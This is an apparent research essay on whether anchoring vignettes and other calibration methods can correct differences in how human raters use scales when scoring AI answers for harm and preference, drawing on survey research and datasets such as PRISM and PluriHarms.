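Correlations with test results can also mislead. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* reports that vignettes can turn the relationship between countries' average achievement and their students' self-ratings from negative to positive. Supporters see this as an improvement because the relationship within countries is usually positive. But the note finds that the corrected scales have different underlying dimensions from the uncorrected ones, so they may no longer measure the same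 qualities. Misordering might contribute to the reversal. If weaker students misorder vignettes more often and researchers give those students the lowest possible position, corrected ratings will tend to rise with achievement even if the students' real attitudes don't.

### Choosing the vignettes

A vignette is informative if it separates people whom the researcher wants to distinguish. King and Wand developed methods for finding such vignettes, so that a survey can leave out the rest and cost less. One of their measures is entropy:

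H = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

where p_k is the share of people at position k among the vignettes. If everyone rates themselves above two vignettes, H is 0 and the vignettes reveal no differences. If people are spread evenly over all five positions, H reaches its maximum of 1.61. A researcher can calculate H for each combination of vignettes in a pilot survey and keep the smallest set that preserves most of the information. Random answers also spread people across positions, however, so a high H does not show that a vignette is clear.

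The best spacing between vignettes depends on their purpose. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends spreading them evenly across the range of self-ratings, with some close to each respondent's own level. A mobility vignette about someone who can run 500 miles a day would be useless, because everyone would rate themselves below that person. Estimating a slope requires widely spaced vignettes, but very extreme ones produce scores at the ends of the slider, where differences disappear. Benjamin and colleagues found another reason to match vignettes to the level of the target items. Many demographic groups gave similar average scores to questions rated around 70, but different average scores to questions rated around 55.

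World Health Organization surveys usually had five to seven vignettes per question, and sometimes 12, because they covered very different populations. *Anchoring Vignettes* suggests that far fewer may be enough within a single culture. It also proposes adaptive surveys, in which a computer chooses each vignette based on previous answers, although this would need a new statistical method.

Vignettes add a lot of work when a survey has only one question to correct, since five vignettes turn one rating into six. Showing each vignette to only some respondents saves time, but researchers still have to write, test and translate every vignette. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, demographics explained only 7% of the variance in offsets and 14% in slopes, so predicting scale use from demographics would miss most of the differences between individuals.

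Combining several topics in one vignette doesn't necessarily save effort. Topp and colleagues first wrote descriptions that covered all eight areas of their health questionnaire. Participants struggled to find and remember the relevant details, so the team replaced them with separate vignettes for each area.

### Order and format

*Improving Anchoring Vignettes* supports showing vignettes before the self-rating. In its randomised experiments, which used a national telephone survey and an online survey, reading the vignettes first encouraged respondents to define the scale in a common way. This order also makes ratings more comparable without subtracting a noisy estimate from them. If it reduces the differences between raters' offsets, though, a later statistical correction needs more vignettes to remove as much error as it adds.

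Image vignettes can take less effort than text ones. Hu and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,100 people in the United States to text or image vignettes about sleep, mood, mobility and pain. The participants were White, Black, and English- or Spanish-speaking Hispanic. Text vignettes took about twice as long as images. In all four areas, participants put the images in the intended order more often than the text vignettes. Fewer than 20% put the text vignettes about sleep and mobility in the intended order.

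Response consistency seemed better with images than with text for sleep, mood and mobility, and about equal for pain. But vignette equivalence failed in every condition except the text vignettes about sleep. That exception is weak evidence in favor of text, because participants placed the second and third sleep vignettes at nearly the same level. The groups may have agreed about the distances between the vignettes partly because none of them could tell those two apart.

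## Does the method carry over from rating oneself to rating AI answers?

Nora and Paul each rated their own say in government, so part of the difference between their answers could be real, and the vignettes were there to find that part. When several raters score the same AI answer, a gap between their scores can't come from a difference in what they rated. Unlike researchers who survey self-ratings, the developer therefore has to decide whether the text has a single level of harm, which some raters perceive more accurately than others, or a different level for different people.

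The change of target makes response consistency easier to satisfy and vignette equivalence harder.

### Is it easier to be consistent about answers than about oneself?

Most of the reasons people hold themselves to a different standard from the characters in vignettes don't apply when they rate AI answers. People might overstate their own disability to justify claiming benefits, and King and colleagues worried that respondents who feel inferior to the characters might demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". A rater has no such stake in an AI answer about driving tests. Raters can also see everything they are rating. People know far more about their own back pain than any vignette can describe, but a vignette and a new AI answer are both a few paragraphs on a screen. A developer can even use a real model answer as the vignette, mixing it in with the others and asking the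 same question about it.

Consistency can still fail if raters recognise the vignettes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for its InstructGPT model partly by checking whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. A rater who suspects that a vignette is such a check has good reason to give it the score the company wants and rate everything else by their own opinion. The vignettes would then measure how well the rater guesses company policy. Reusing the same vignettes every week invites this suspicion. Raters may also remember the score they gave last time.

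Another risk with invented cases is that raters' background knowledge can affect their ratings of real cases but not of invented ones. Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022), in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, asked experts on political parties to place real parties and three invented ones on a scale from opposing to supporting European integration. Judging by where they put the invented parties, the experts rated Christian Democratic parties as more pro-European than they should have. The researchers tentatively suggest that these parties' historical role in building the European Union raised the ratings. Raters who know which company's model wrote an answer could make the same kind of adjustment, so it would be sensible to hide the source of both the vignettes and the other answers.

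### One joke, three raters

Vignette equivalence, the assumption that all raters perceive a vignette the same way, is the harder problem. A health survey respondent who perceives a vignette differently from everyone else has misunderstood the description. But when raters judge how harmful a text is, a difference in perception may be the kind of judgement the developer wants from them.

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a colleague with a strong foreign accent, and raters score its harm from 0 to 100. Mark finds it nearly harmless and gives it 30. Leila, who has a similar accent and has heard such jokes at work for years, finds it demeaning and gives it 50. Carl finds it as harmless as Mark does, but he scores everything 20 points higher, so he also gives it 50.

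The developer wants to correct the scores with two vignettes and is considering two pairs. One pair is a mild joke and a nasty joke, both other jokes about accents. The other pair is two factual mistakes, a wrong closing time for a pharmacy and advice to take more than the safe dose of a painkiller. The two-vignette formula then gives the joke's corrected score.

| | Score for the joke | Scores for the accent jokes | Corrected | Scores for the factual mistakes | Corrected |
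|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 30 | 20 and 60 | 0.25 | 20 and 60 | 0.25 |
| Leila (sees more harm in jokes about accents) | 50 | 40 and 80 | 0.25 | 20 and 60 | 0.75 |
| Carl (scores everything 20 points higher) | 50 | 40 and 80 | 0.25 | 40 and 80 | 0.25 |

With accent jokes as vignettes, all three raters end up at 0.25. This is right for Carl, who agreed with Mark all along, but wrong for Leila, who uses the slider exactly as Mark does and disagrees with him about the joke. Leila's scores are the same as Carl's, so no statistical method could distinguish the two from these data. Using the factual mistakes as vignettes does separate them, because Leila has no special view of pharmacy opening hours.

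We can write down what the correction removes. Let rater i perceive item k at the level

v_k + u_i + w_ik

where v_k is the level an average rater perceives, u_i is the additional harm that this rater sees in everything, and w_ik is the additional harm they see in this item in particular. The rater reports a + b × (perceived level), with a personal offset a and slope b. If items 1 and 2 are the lower and higher vignettes, the corrected score is

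[(v_k − v_1) + (w_ik − w_i1)] / [(v_2 − v_1) + (w_i2 − w_i1)]

The offset and slope cancel, as they should, but so does u_i, whichever vignettes the developer chose. The rater's particular view of the item, w_ik, remains only to the extent that it differs from their view of the vignettes. For Leila, w is 20 for every joke about accents, so it cancels in the first pair and remains in the second.

Losing u_i matters because a person who thinks chatbots do more harm across the board, perhaps from working with people whom such systems hurt, looks the same as a person who likes high numbers. Researchers comparing people's eyesight could use an eye chart to resolve this kind of ambiguity. For harm, the nearest substitute is to ask for a decision as well as a score, such as whether the assistant should have refused. If Leila would block the joke and Carl would not, that supports the idea that they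 perceive its harm differently, but doesn't prove it, because people also differ in how much harm they require before blocking something.

Comparing a person's self-rating with their vignette ratings helps when their errors about the vignettes and about themselves cancel, but when they rate AI outputs, the same cancellation can remove an opinion they hold.

### When people rated politicians, parties and countries

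Political scientists have long asked people to place things other than themselves on a common scale. In *A Method of Scaling*, Aldrich and McKelvey (1977) developed the straight-line model behind the two-vignette formula and applied it to the American presidential elections of 1968 and 1972. They assumed that each candidate has one true position, that voters perceive it with random error, and that voters' use of the scale then distorts what they report. They needed no vignettes because the candidates served as the fixed examples.

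This works only if voters have unbiased perceptions of the candidates. Anyone who places all the candidates too far to the right is assumed to use the scale oddly, even if they really see the candidates that way. King and colleagues point out that a politician who manages to be "all things to all people" makes a poor anchor. An AI developer makes the same assumption if they have raters score a shared set of answers and treat every consistent difference between raters as a difference in how they use the scale, as models of rater severity normally do.

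Jessee (2020), in *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, kept the framework but added anchoring vignettes to estimate how people use the scale without assuming that they all perceive a politician alike. Contrary to earlier arguments, most of the variation in Americans' ratings of political ideology came from differences in perception rather than scale use. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how they perceived Republican politicians, but they disagreed strongly about the ideology of Democratic politicians and the Supreme Court.

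This precedent is the closest to the joke, and it supports both sides. Jessee used vignettes to keep a disagreement that the older method could have misclassified as scale use. But if perception explains most of the variation in ratings of a charged subject, a careless correction could remove more difference of opinion than difference in scale use. The result also depends on Democrats and Republicans perceiving the vignettes alike. If they don't, some of the difference in perception that Jessee found could be scale use, or the reverse.

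Surveys of party experts face a different problem because the raters seldom rate the same things, which is also true of AI datasets such as PRISM. A Swedish expert places Swedish parties and a British expert places British ones, so nobody can tell whether a 4 out of 10 means the same in both countries. In the 2010 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, every expert also placed three invented parties on the economic left–right scale. One favoured steeply progressive taxes and active regulation, one preferred spending cuts to new taxes, and one wanted minimal regulation and widespread privatization. In *The European Common Space*, Bakker, Jolly and colleagues (2014) used these placements to put 118 parties from 14 countries on one scale, based on ratings from 224 experts. Nearly 89% of the experts placed the invented parties in the expected order. Experts on Greece, on average, placed the two invented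 right-wing parties level, and the researchers dropped Greece from the analysis.

The corrected order of the parties within each country was close to the uncorrected order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81 in every country and rarely below 0.90. Bakker and colleagues took this as a reason to trust earlier surveys that had no vignettes, but it is weak support. If all Swedish experts placed every party two points too far left, the order of the Swedish parties would stay the same, and the comparison with Britain would still be wrong.

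A newer study, *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence. It combined surveys from Europe, Latin America, North America, Australia and Israel, in which 666 experts placed 434 parties from 48 countries. Across all parties, raw and corrected positions had a correlation of 0.992. With both sets of positions converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the correction moved the average party by 0.022 and no party by more than 0.099. Experts in North America tended to place parties too far left, by about 17% of the standard deviation of party positions, and experts in Latin America too far right, by about 11%. In Israel, experts exaggerated the distances between parties by about 17%.

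The vignettes therefore linked experts who had no party in common, and they showed that the raw averages were nearly comparable. The corrections changed the order of the parties least on social and cultural questions, where Bakker, Jolly and Polk had expected larger corrections because the content of those questions varies by country. Raters don't necessarily differ more in how they use a scale when the subject is contested.

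I would hesitate to expect the same of crowd workers who judge harm.

Party experts share a professional vocabulary, and several of them rate each party, so individual habits partly average out. These studies also checked whether experts understood the vignettes the same way mainly by looking at the order in which they placed the invented parties, which is an easy test to pass. In the newest survey, North American experts placed the invented centre party considerably further left than other experts did. They could be using the scale differently, or they could have a different view of what counts as moderate. This distinction hardly matters for placing parties, because the researchers assume that each party has one true position and want to remove both kinds of difference, but it matters a great deal when raters judge a joke about accents.

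De la Cerda and colleagues excluded the eight experts who had misordered the invented parties, presuming that they had misunderstood the scale. That is reasonable for descriptions of tax policy, but it would be dangerous to copy for contested material. If a developer used contested jokes as vignettes and dropped everyone who ranked them unusually, it could exclude the people with a different view of what is demeaning.

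V-Dem, a project that measures democracy around the world, works on a larger scale. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, count over 4,200 country experts. Some rate several countries, and some rate hypothetical cases, or vignettes. According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, the project uses both kinds of overlap to estimate how much perceptions of the scale differ between experts on different countries, and publishes each estimate with a range of uncertainty. Using both is a sensible precaution because, if experts misread a vignette, their ratings of real countries still provide some basis for comparison. AI developers could likewise combine vignettes with ordinary answers that several raters score.

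### Whose judgement should the scores represent?

Whether it is legitimate to remove a difference between raters depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how the system should behave.

If raters extend the designers' judgement, their task is to answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Correcting the ratings raises no special difficulty in this role. The correction may even remove Leila's view of the joke, since the company asked her to apply its standard, not her own. One can object to a company defining harm in this way, and Coyne mentions the risk of elitism and paternalism, but these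 objections apply to the role, not to the vignettes.

When ratings are evidence about facts, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, differences in scale use and errors of perception are both a nuisance. But it isn't always clear who is in error. Coyne cites the argument that often only the people in a situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. If harm is a fact, Leila may know more about this joke than Mark does, and a correction that moves her rating to his would then discard the best evidence available.

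Raters may also provide evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne recommends this role for judging offensiveness, where community standards determine the answer, and argues that the spread of opinion is then what should be estimated. Suppose that a fifth of the public sees the joke as Leila does and the rest see it as Mark does. Correcting their scores with vignettes about accents would make it look as if everyone agrees. If that fifth consisted of people like Carl instead, the uncorrected scores would show a division that doesn't exist. The quality of the correction matters most to a developer when raters are used in this role.

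Authority is different because it depends on who the raters are. Coyne imagines a random, representative group that acts as a "mini-legislature", and recommends it for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. Adjusting the group's scores afterwards looks uncomfortably like altering votes. But averaging the raw scores isn't neutral either, because someone who uses the whole slider moves the average more than someone who stays near the middle. An adjustment seems defensible if the raters know the rule before they start and the developer can't change it after seeing the results. A yes-or-no vote avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

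Coyne's distinction also affects how developers should judge a correction. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check when they are all trying to match the designers or a fact, but not for community opinion or authority, where there is no reason to expect agreement. In the joke example, the accent vignettes made three people's ratings agree perfectly even though one of them disagreed with the other two.

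Many projects don't tell raters which role they have. Coyne notes that the instructions for InstructGPT's raters called for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Vignettes can't fix this, because Mark may report what he thinks most people would find offensive while Leila reports what offends her.

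### Vignettes that both sides could accept

The best argument for correcting scores is that raw scores already distort people's opinions. Suppose a company has three raters score each joke and blocks any joke with an average harm score above 40. Whether Carl is one of the three then matters. Three raters who think and score like Mark would give this joke an average of 30, while three who think like Mark but score like Carl would give it 50 and have it blocked, though nobody in either group considers it very harmful. Nobody chose to give Carl's scoring habit that influence, and the developer can't see it where raters seldom score the same answers.

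Opponents can reply that uncorrected scores at least keep Leila's objection in the data, where someone might notice it, whereas a bad correction removes it. Whoever writes the vignettes also decides which examples count as equally harmful for everyone, and that person will often work for the company and share the majority's view. King and colleagues made a related point about an older method, in which researchers compare answers with questions that experts believe to be free of DIF. They pointed out that somebody must first know that those anchor questions are sound.

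Both arguments are good, but they apply to different vignettes. Anchors endanger Leila when they touch on what she and Mark disagree about, so contested jokes, political claims, religion and sexual content are poor choices, even if those are the outputs the developer most wants to correct. A supporter of correction could accept anchors based on mistakes with plain consequences instead, such as a recipe that ruins a dinner, a wrong train time that costs someone a day's work, or the painkiller advice. An opponent could accept them too if people from the groups most likely to disagree first explain how they understand each one and the developer keeps the raw scores.

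Raters can disagree about a vignette even when its content is plain. A nurse may find the painkiller advice far more alarming than a student does, and the correction would then make the nurse's other harm scores too low. Using several unrelated mistakes reduces this error, because few people have special knowledge of medicines, trains and cooking at once.

Moving the vignettes away from the contested subject also loses some of the advantage that AI ratings had over self-ratings, because the correction now assumes that Carl adds the same 20 points to a joke as to a wrong train time. That assumption may be wrong, since people might use the slider to rate practical damage when an answer gives a wrong train time and disrespect when it makes a joke. If so, the two belong on separate scales, as King and colleagues recommend for any quality with several dimensions. The disrespect scale would need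 its own vignettes, and examples of disrespect that everyone perceives alike are much harder to find. It may therefore be better to leave the scores on that scale uncorrected and report the groups separately.

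## How much would removing scale differences change AI feedback?

Even a perfect correction would not change the most common kind of feedback, a choice between two answers to the same request. Suppose a rater perceives answer A at a higher level than answer B and would score each as a + b × level. If b is above zero, A gets the higher score whatever the value of a, and A stays ahead when a and b are removed. The same is true of curved scales, if a higher level always means a higher score, and of picking the best answer from a list of ten.

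Vignettes therefore can't improve a reward model that learns from plain choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They also can't help projects that collect grades but use only their order, as early work at Anthropic did with its eight grades. A correction can even do harm here, because it reverses every preference of a rater who scored the two vignettes in the wrong order.

### Which feedback can change?

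Graded preferences can change, but only through the slope. The difference between one rater's scores for A and B is

(a + b × level_A) − (a + b × level_B) = b × (level_A − level_B)

so the offset cancels. A rater who stretches the scale may call an answer "much better" when another rater, who perceives the same gap, calls it "slightly better". Ties depend on the slope too. To rank the 21 models in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues turned people's scores into wins and losses, with a tie threshold of five points. Someone with a slope of one half turns an eight-point gap into four points, which counts as a tie.

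| Feedback | Can the offset change it? | Can the slope change it? |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice between two answers | No | No |
| One rater's grade, such as "much better" | No | Yes |
| A score out of 100 | Yes | Yes |
| A harm label based on a cut-off score | Yes | Yes |
| The gap between two models' average scores, same raters for both | No | Yes |
| The gap between two models' average scores, different raters | Yes | Yes |

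The size of the change depends on what the developer does with the scores. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, offsets had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and the random error in a single score had a standard deviation of nearly 18. Suppose five people score an answer whose harm level is 55, and the developer blocks any answer with an average above 50. Their average will wrongly fall below 50 about 28% of the time. Removing every offset would lower this to 27%, because random error causes most of the mistakes.

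Suppose a company compares two models. Twenty people each score 50 answers from the first model, and 20 other people do the same for the second. With 1,000 scores per model, random error typically shifts the difference between the two averages by 0.8 points. Offsets shift it by 2.5 points, because they average out over 20 people instead of 1,000 scores. Removing the offsets would make this comparison much more precise. The company could also have the same 40 people score both models, which cancels the offsets without any vignettes.

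### A correction for 1,394 PRISM raters

Raj measured how much individual corrections improve predictions of people's scores. The method, PEBS, uses a reward model's predictions instead of vignettes as the common reference, and it has three steps.

First, Raj trained a reward model on 26,876 pairs of answers from PRISM, pooling all the raters. It predicted 64% of the choices made by people whose data it had not seen. Second, Raj fitted a line to each rater's scores:

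score = offset + slope × predicted reward + error

A higher offset means the rater gives higher scores. Third, the method shrinks each rater's offset and slope towards the average for all raters, as the shrunken vignette correction does, but using the rater's ordinary scores instead of vignette scores.

In PRISM, the real offsets had a standard deviation of almost 11 points (a variance of 115.7), and the scores scattered around the common line with a standard deviation of 23.5. A rater with six scores, the minimum for inclusion, keeps 56% of their estimated offset, while a rater with 50, roughly the average in PRISM, keeps 91%.

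Raj repeatedly held back a fifth of each person's scores and predicted them from the rest.

| Calibration | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Individual offsets and slopes, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Individual offsets and slopes, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Individual calibration with shrinkage reduces the error by 8.58% compared with a single calibration (95% confidence interval 7.59% to 9.42%). The improvement is reliable but amounts to only 2.2 points on a 100-point slider. It removes roughly 16% of the squared error. The rest comes from the reward model's mistakes, personal tastes that a straight-line calibration can't capture, and random error. Predictions improved for 72% of raters and worsened for 28%.

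Most of the gain comes from correcting the offset, which means accounting for how high a person usually scores. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The offset's contribution remained even when Raj shuffled the predicted rewards so that they contained no information.

The model preferred the same answer as the rater in 68.34% of pairs, both with and without individual calibration. This was expected, because calibration with a positive slope cannot change which answer is preferred. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the result. Calibration improved the probability that the model gave to people's actual choices by 5.7% on a logarithmic measure, but the gain came from a minority of unusual raters, and the median pair barely changed.

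In one trial, Raj trained a language model against the reward with and without the correction to see whether it made the model better. Once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, the uncorrected version collapsed and the corrected one did not. Raj also replaced the original preference labels with ones from the corrected reward model and trained two new models on them, which were better at predicting the choices of people not seen in training, by 9 and 13 percentage points.

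The second result is hard to attribute to the correction. When the slope is positive, individual calibration can't change which of two answers the reward model prefers for a given rater, so the improvement may come from replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's predictions. The first result is more relevant because this kind of training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, but it comes from a single trial with one pair of models.

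The reduction in error did carry over to other scores. It was 9.66% in PluriHarms, and it appeared with all three reward models that Raj tried on the two datasets. The reduction was only 0.47% for the graded preferences in MultiPref, where raters compare two answers on a five-point scale, although Raj's formula had forecast 17.96% from the spread of the data. Raj attributes this to the method's assumption that scores are normally distributed, which doesn't hold on a five-point scale. The result also fits the algebra above, because PEBS gets most of its gain from the offset, which cancels in a comparison.

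### Could demographics stand in for vignettes?

Surveys often give vignettes to a subsample and predict everyone else's scale use from demographics. Among people who rate AI outputs, this would probably miss most of the variation. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained raters' individual offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and the offset remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance. Knowing raters' gender would reduce the typical unexplained offset from 10.8 points to 10.7.

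Errors in Raj's estimates could hide only a little of the link with demographics, because most raters scored dozens of answers. Raj also looked at each characteristic separately, and combinations might explain more. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, and 6.9% when interactions between traits were included.

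These percentages understate how much of the difference between raters the traits explain, because most of the variance in harm scores comes from differences between the prompts. If differences between raters made up 10% of the total variance, a model that explained 2.3% of the total could account for almost a quarter of those differences. But the larger model used 24 predictors for only 100 raters, and 24 random predictors would explain about a quarter of the variance in 100 people's average scores. The evidence that traits can usefully predict raters' scores is therefore weak, and a developer who wants to correct individual raters should have each of them score the vignettes.

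A subsample may still be enough for comparing groups, since that requires only the average difference in how they use the scale. PRISM is weak evidence that such differences are small elsewhere, because all its participants spoke English and did online studies for pay. Scale use could vary much more between groups that differ in language or in experience with rating scales.

### What does a PRISM rater's offset contain?

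PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so a low average score may come from poor answers instead of strict scoring, and PEBS doesn't separate the two. Raj subtracts the average predicted reward for a rater's answers from each prediction, which makes the offset equal to the rater's average score. Someone who received poor answers therefore gets a low offset, even if the reward model predicted low rewards for those answers.

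People in PRISM had quite different conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did, and that older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Models' refusals lowered scores, and so did statements that an AI has no personal opinions, though less strongly. A participant who likes to ask about abortion may therefore have a low average because the models kept declining to answer.

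One of Raj's tests suggests that about a third of the gain from correcting for offsets depends on the particular conversation. The correction reduced error by 8.58% when Raj held back random scores, but by only 5.88% when Raj held back whole conversations. If an offset were purely a personal habit, it would predict scores equally well in new and familiar conversations. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because participants had about six conversations each, so both tests used roughly four fifths of a person's scores for calibration.

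The remaining two thirds are consistent across a person's conversations, but they don't necessarily come from how that person uses the scale. A person may always choose difficult topics or generally dislike the way chatbots write. Raj mentions differences in values between cultures as one plausible source of the variation that demographics don't explain.

Having raters score common items can partly separate differences between the raters from differences between the answers they received. Suppose Vera's scores in PRISM average 55 and Omar's average 70. If both then score the same ten answers and Vera's average is five points lower, about five of the 15 points come from the raters and the other ten from the answers they received in PRISM. With a random error of 18 points in each score, this comparison would typically be off by eight points, so ten common answers are too few to say much about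 these two raters. With more than a thousand raters, we could estimate fairly precisely how much of the variation in offsets comes from the answers.

Individual calibration helped about as much in PluriHarms, where all raters scored the same prompts, as in PRISM, so raters differ widely even when they see the same content. Vignettes would still be needed to separate differences in how raters use the scale from differences in how much harm they perceive.

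### When one person scores the same answer 10, 50 and 100

Offsets and slopes describe habits that stay the same from one answer to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for inconsistent scores and found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer from the same model to the same message at least 15 points apart. The gaps averaged 35 points and went up to 90. The cases include the greetings that one person scored 10, 50 and 100, and an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, which someone scored 89 and then 15.

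The team judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion to report. In another 14, the person had probably formed one on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. In four cases the person seemed confused about the task, and in one they seemed to have a real opinion that hadn't settled. These labels are interpretations. The cases show how extreme inconsistency can be, but the team selected them for their large gaps, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

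Vignettes can't repair such scores. If the vignettes showed that the person who rated the greetings scores everything ten points too high, the corrected scores would be 0, 40 and 90, which are still as far apart. If the vignettes showed a slope of one half, the correction would double the gaps. Repeated items are a better way to find this problem.

Wording can also change a person's score. PluriHarms contains two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of paired scores differed by more than 30 points. But some of these differences may be reasonable. The first request refers to ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while the second refers to maximising power output, and raters gave the first 15 points more on average. For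 two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, the averages were identical and only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

To see how inconsistent raters affect safety decisions, the team compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. Less variation within a theme counted as greater consistency. In simulations, they drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt by majority, with a cut-off of 50. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the label for 18.6% of prompts.

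That headline figure may combine two separate comparisons. In the paper's appendix, 17 labels changed when the team kept only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11% of the 150 prompts, while the two counts add up to 28, or about 19%.

A larger problem is that the measure of consistency can count real differences in severity as inconsistency. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include mild and severe requests. A careful rater might score four requests about self-harm 10, 40, 70 and 95 because they differ in severity, but someone who scored all four 90 would look more consistent. People who score most things near 100 also have little room to vary. This may be partly why the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and why the correlation between inconsistency and a person's average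 score was −0.65.

Removing "inconsistent" raters therefore largely means removing people who give low scores, so unsurprisingly some labels change. Those people may have been careless, may see less harm, or may just use the lower part of the slider. Vignettes could help identify the third group, whose opinions would otherwise be lost for no good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

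### Scores that don't rise with severity

The argument so far assumes that raters give higher scores to items they perceive as more severe. Mishra and colleagues tested whether groups' scores also rise with severity as other people judge it. In one dataset, raters from different backgrounds scored the harm in AI-generated images from 0 to 4, and trained raters following written guidelines marked the same images safe or unsafe.

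The team's first measure was the share of images at each score that the trained raters had marked unsafe. This share should rise with the score. If it were 10% at score 0, 40% at scores 1, 2 and 3, and 90% at score 4, the three middle scores would mean the same thing. The second measure shows whether unsafe images tend to get higher scores than safe ones, which can be true of a group's scores even if the middle ones are interchangeable.

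Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. Among East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3. These raters could tell clearly harmful images from harmless ones, but their intermediate scores didn't match severity as defined in the guidelines.

The result changes with the standard of comparison. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other crowd raters instead of the trained raters, Black groups did worst on both measures. They suggest that the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement does. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments scored for toxicity, groups for whom religion was important did worse on the first measure, and people aged 18 to 24 did best overall. The comments came from websites popular with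 that age group, so younger raters may have understood the slang better.

A straight-line correction can't fix a scale on which 1, 2 and 3 mean the same thing, because the scores don't contain the missing distinctions. Two vignettes near the ends of the scale wouldn't reveal the problem. The same pattern can also come from a group that makes careful distinctions according to a different idea of harm. Mishra and colleagues avoid assuming a common scale for all raters because that would treat such differences in perception as error. They recommend examining the images behind an unusual pattern and warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

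### How stable is "much better"?

Offsets and slopes don't affect choices between two answers, but people still change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

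| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

In almost a third of cases, the person did not choose the same answer again. This limits how well any reward model can predict individual choices, and correcting for scale use cannot raise that limit. Strong preferences look more stable than weak ones, which makes sense, but with so few judgements from ten people, the difference could be due to chance.

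Stability also depends on the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rate some of the pairs again in reverse order. The two ratings matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. Repeating an exact rating is harder than choosing the same side again, so these judgements seem more stable than preferences, although 24 repeats are a small sample.

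*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on the "much better" judgements, 291 of the 821 that had passed its quality checks, because weak preferences were less reliable. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it makes the data depend on how each rater uses the scale, which would not matter if the data recorded only which answer each rater preferred. Suppose two people each judge 100 pairs and have equally strong preferences, but one says "much better" 60 times and the other 20 times. The first person then has three times as much influence on the reward model. Correcting for this difference would not change either person's choices, but it could change which choices the developer keeps. To make the correction, the developer would need all raters to grade the same few pairs of answers, which would show how large a gap each person requires before saying "much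 better".

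## Can other methods remove scale differences as well?

Rating vignettes takes time, so a developer has good reason to look for a faster correction or a way to prevent raters from using the scale differently. One correction takes no extra rater time because it uses only the scores that raters have already given.

### Standardising each rater's scores

Researchers who evaluate machine translation often subtract a rater's average from each of that rater's scores, then divide by the standard deviation of the scores:

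z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means a rating is one standard deviation above that rater's average. *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about the English language, used z-scores because some raters may be more generous than others even if they rank the answers alike. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) standardised crowd workers' scores in the same way, then averaged them for each translation system. In its text-based evaluation, raw and standardised scores mostly agreed, but a few systems would have ranked better on their raw scores.

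If a rater's scores follow a + b × level, with b above zero, their average score is a + b × (average level) and their standard deviation is b × (standard deviation of the levels). The formula therefore gives

z = (level − average level) / (standard deviation of the levels)

The offset a and the slope b are gone, as intended, but the average and standard deviation that remain are those of the answers this rater happened to receive. Suppose Hana and Luis use a 0–100 slider in exactly the same way, but Hana scores three answers from a good chatbot and Luis scores three from a poor one.

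| | Raw scores | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Luis | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |

Hana's worst answer was 20 points better than Luis's best, but its standardised score is two standard deviations lower. These raw scores needed no correction, and standardising erased the whole difference between the two chatbots.

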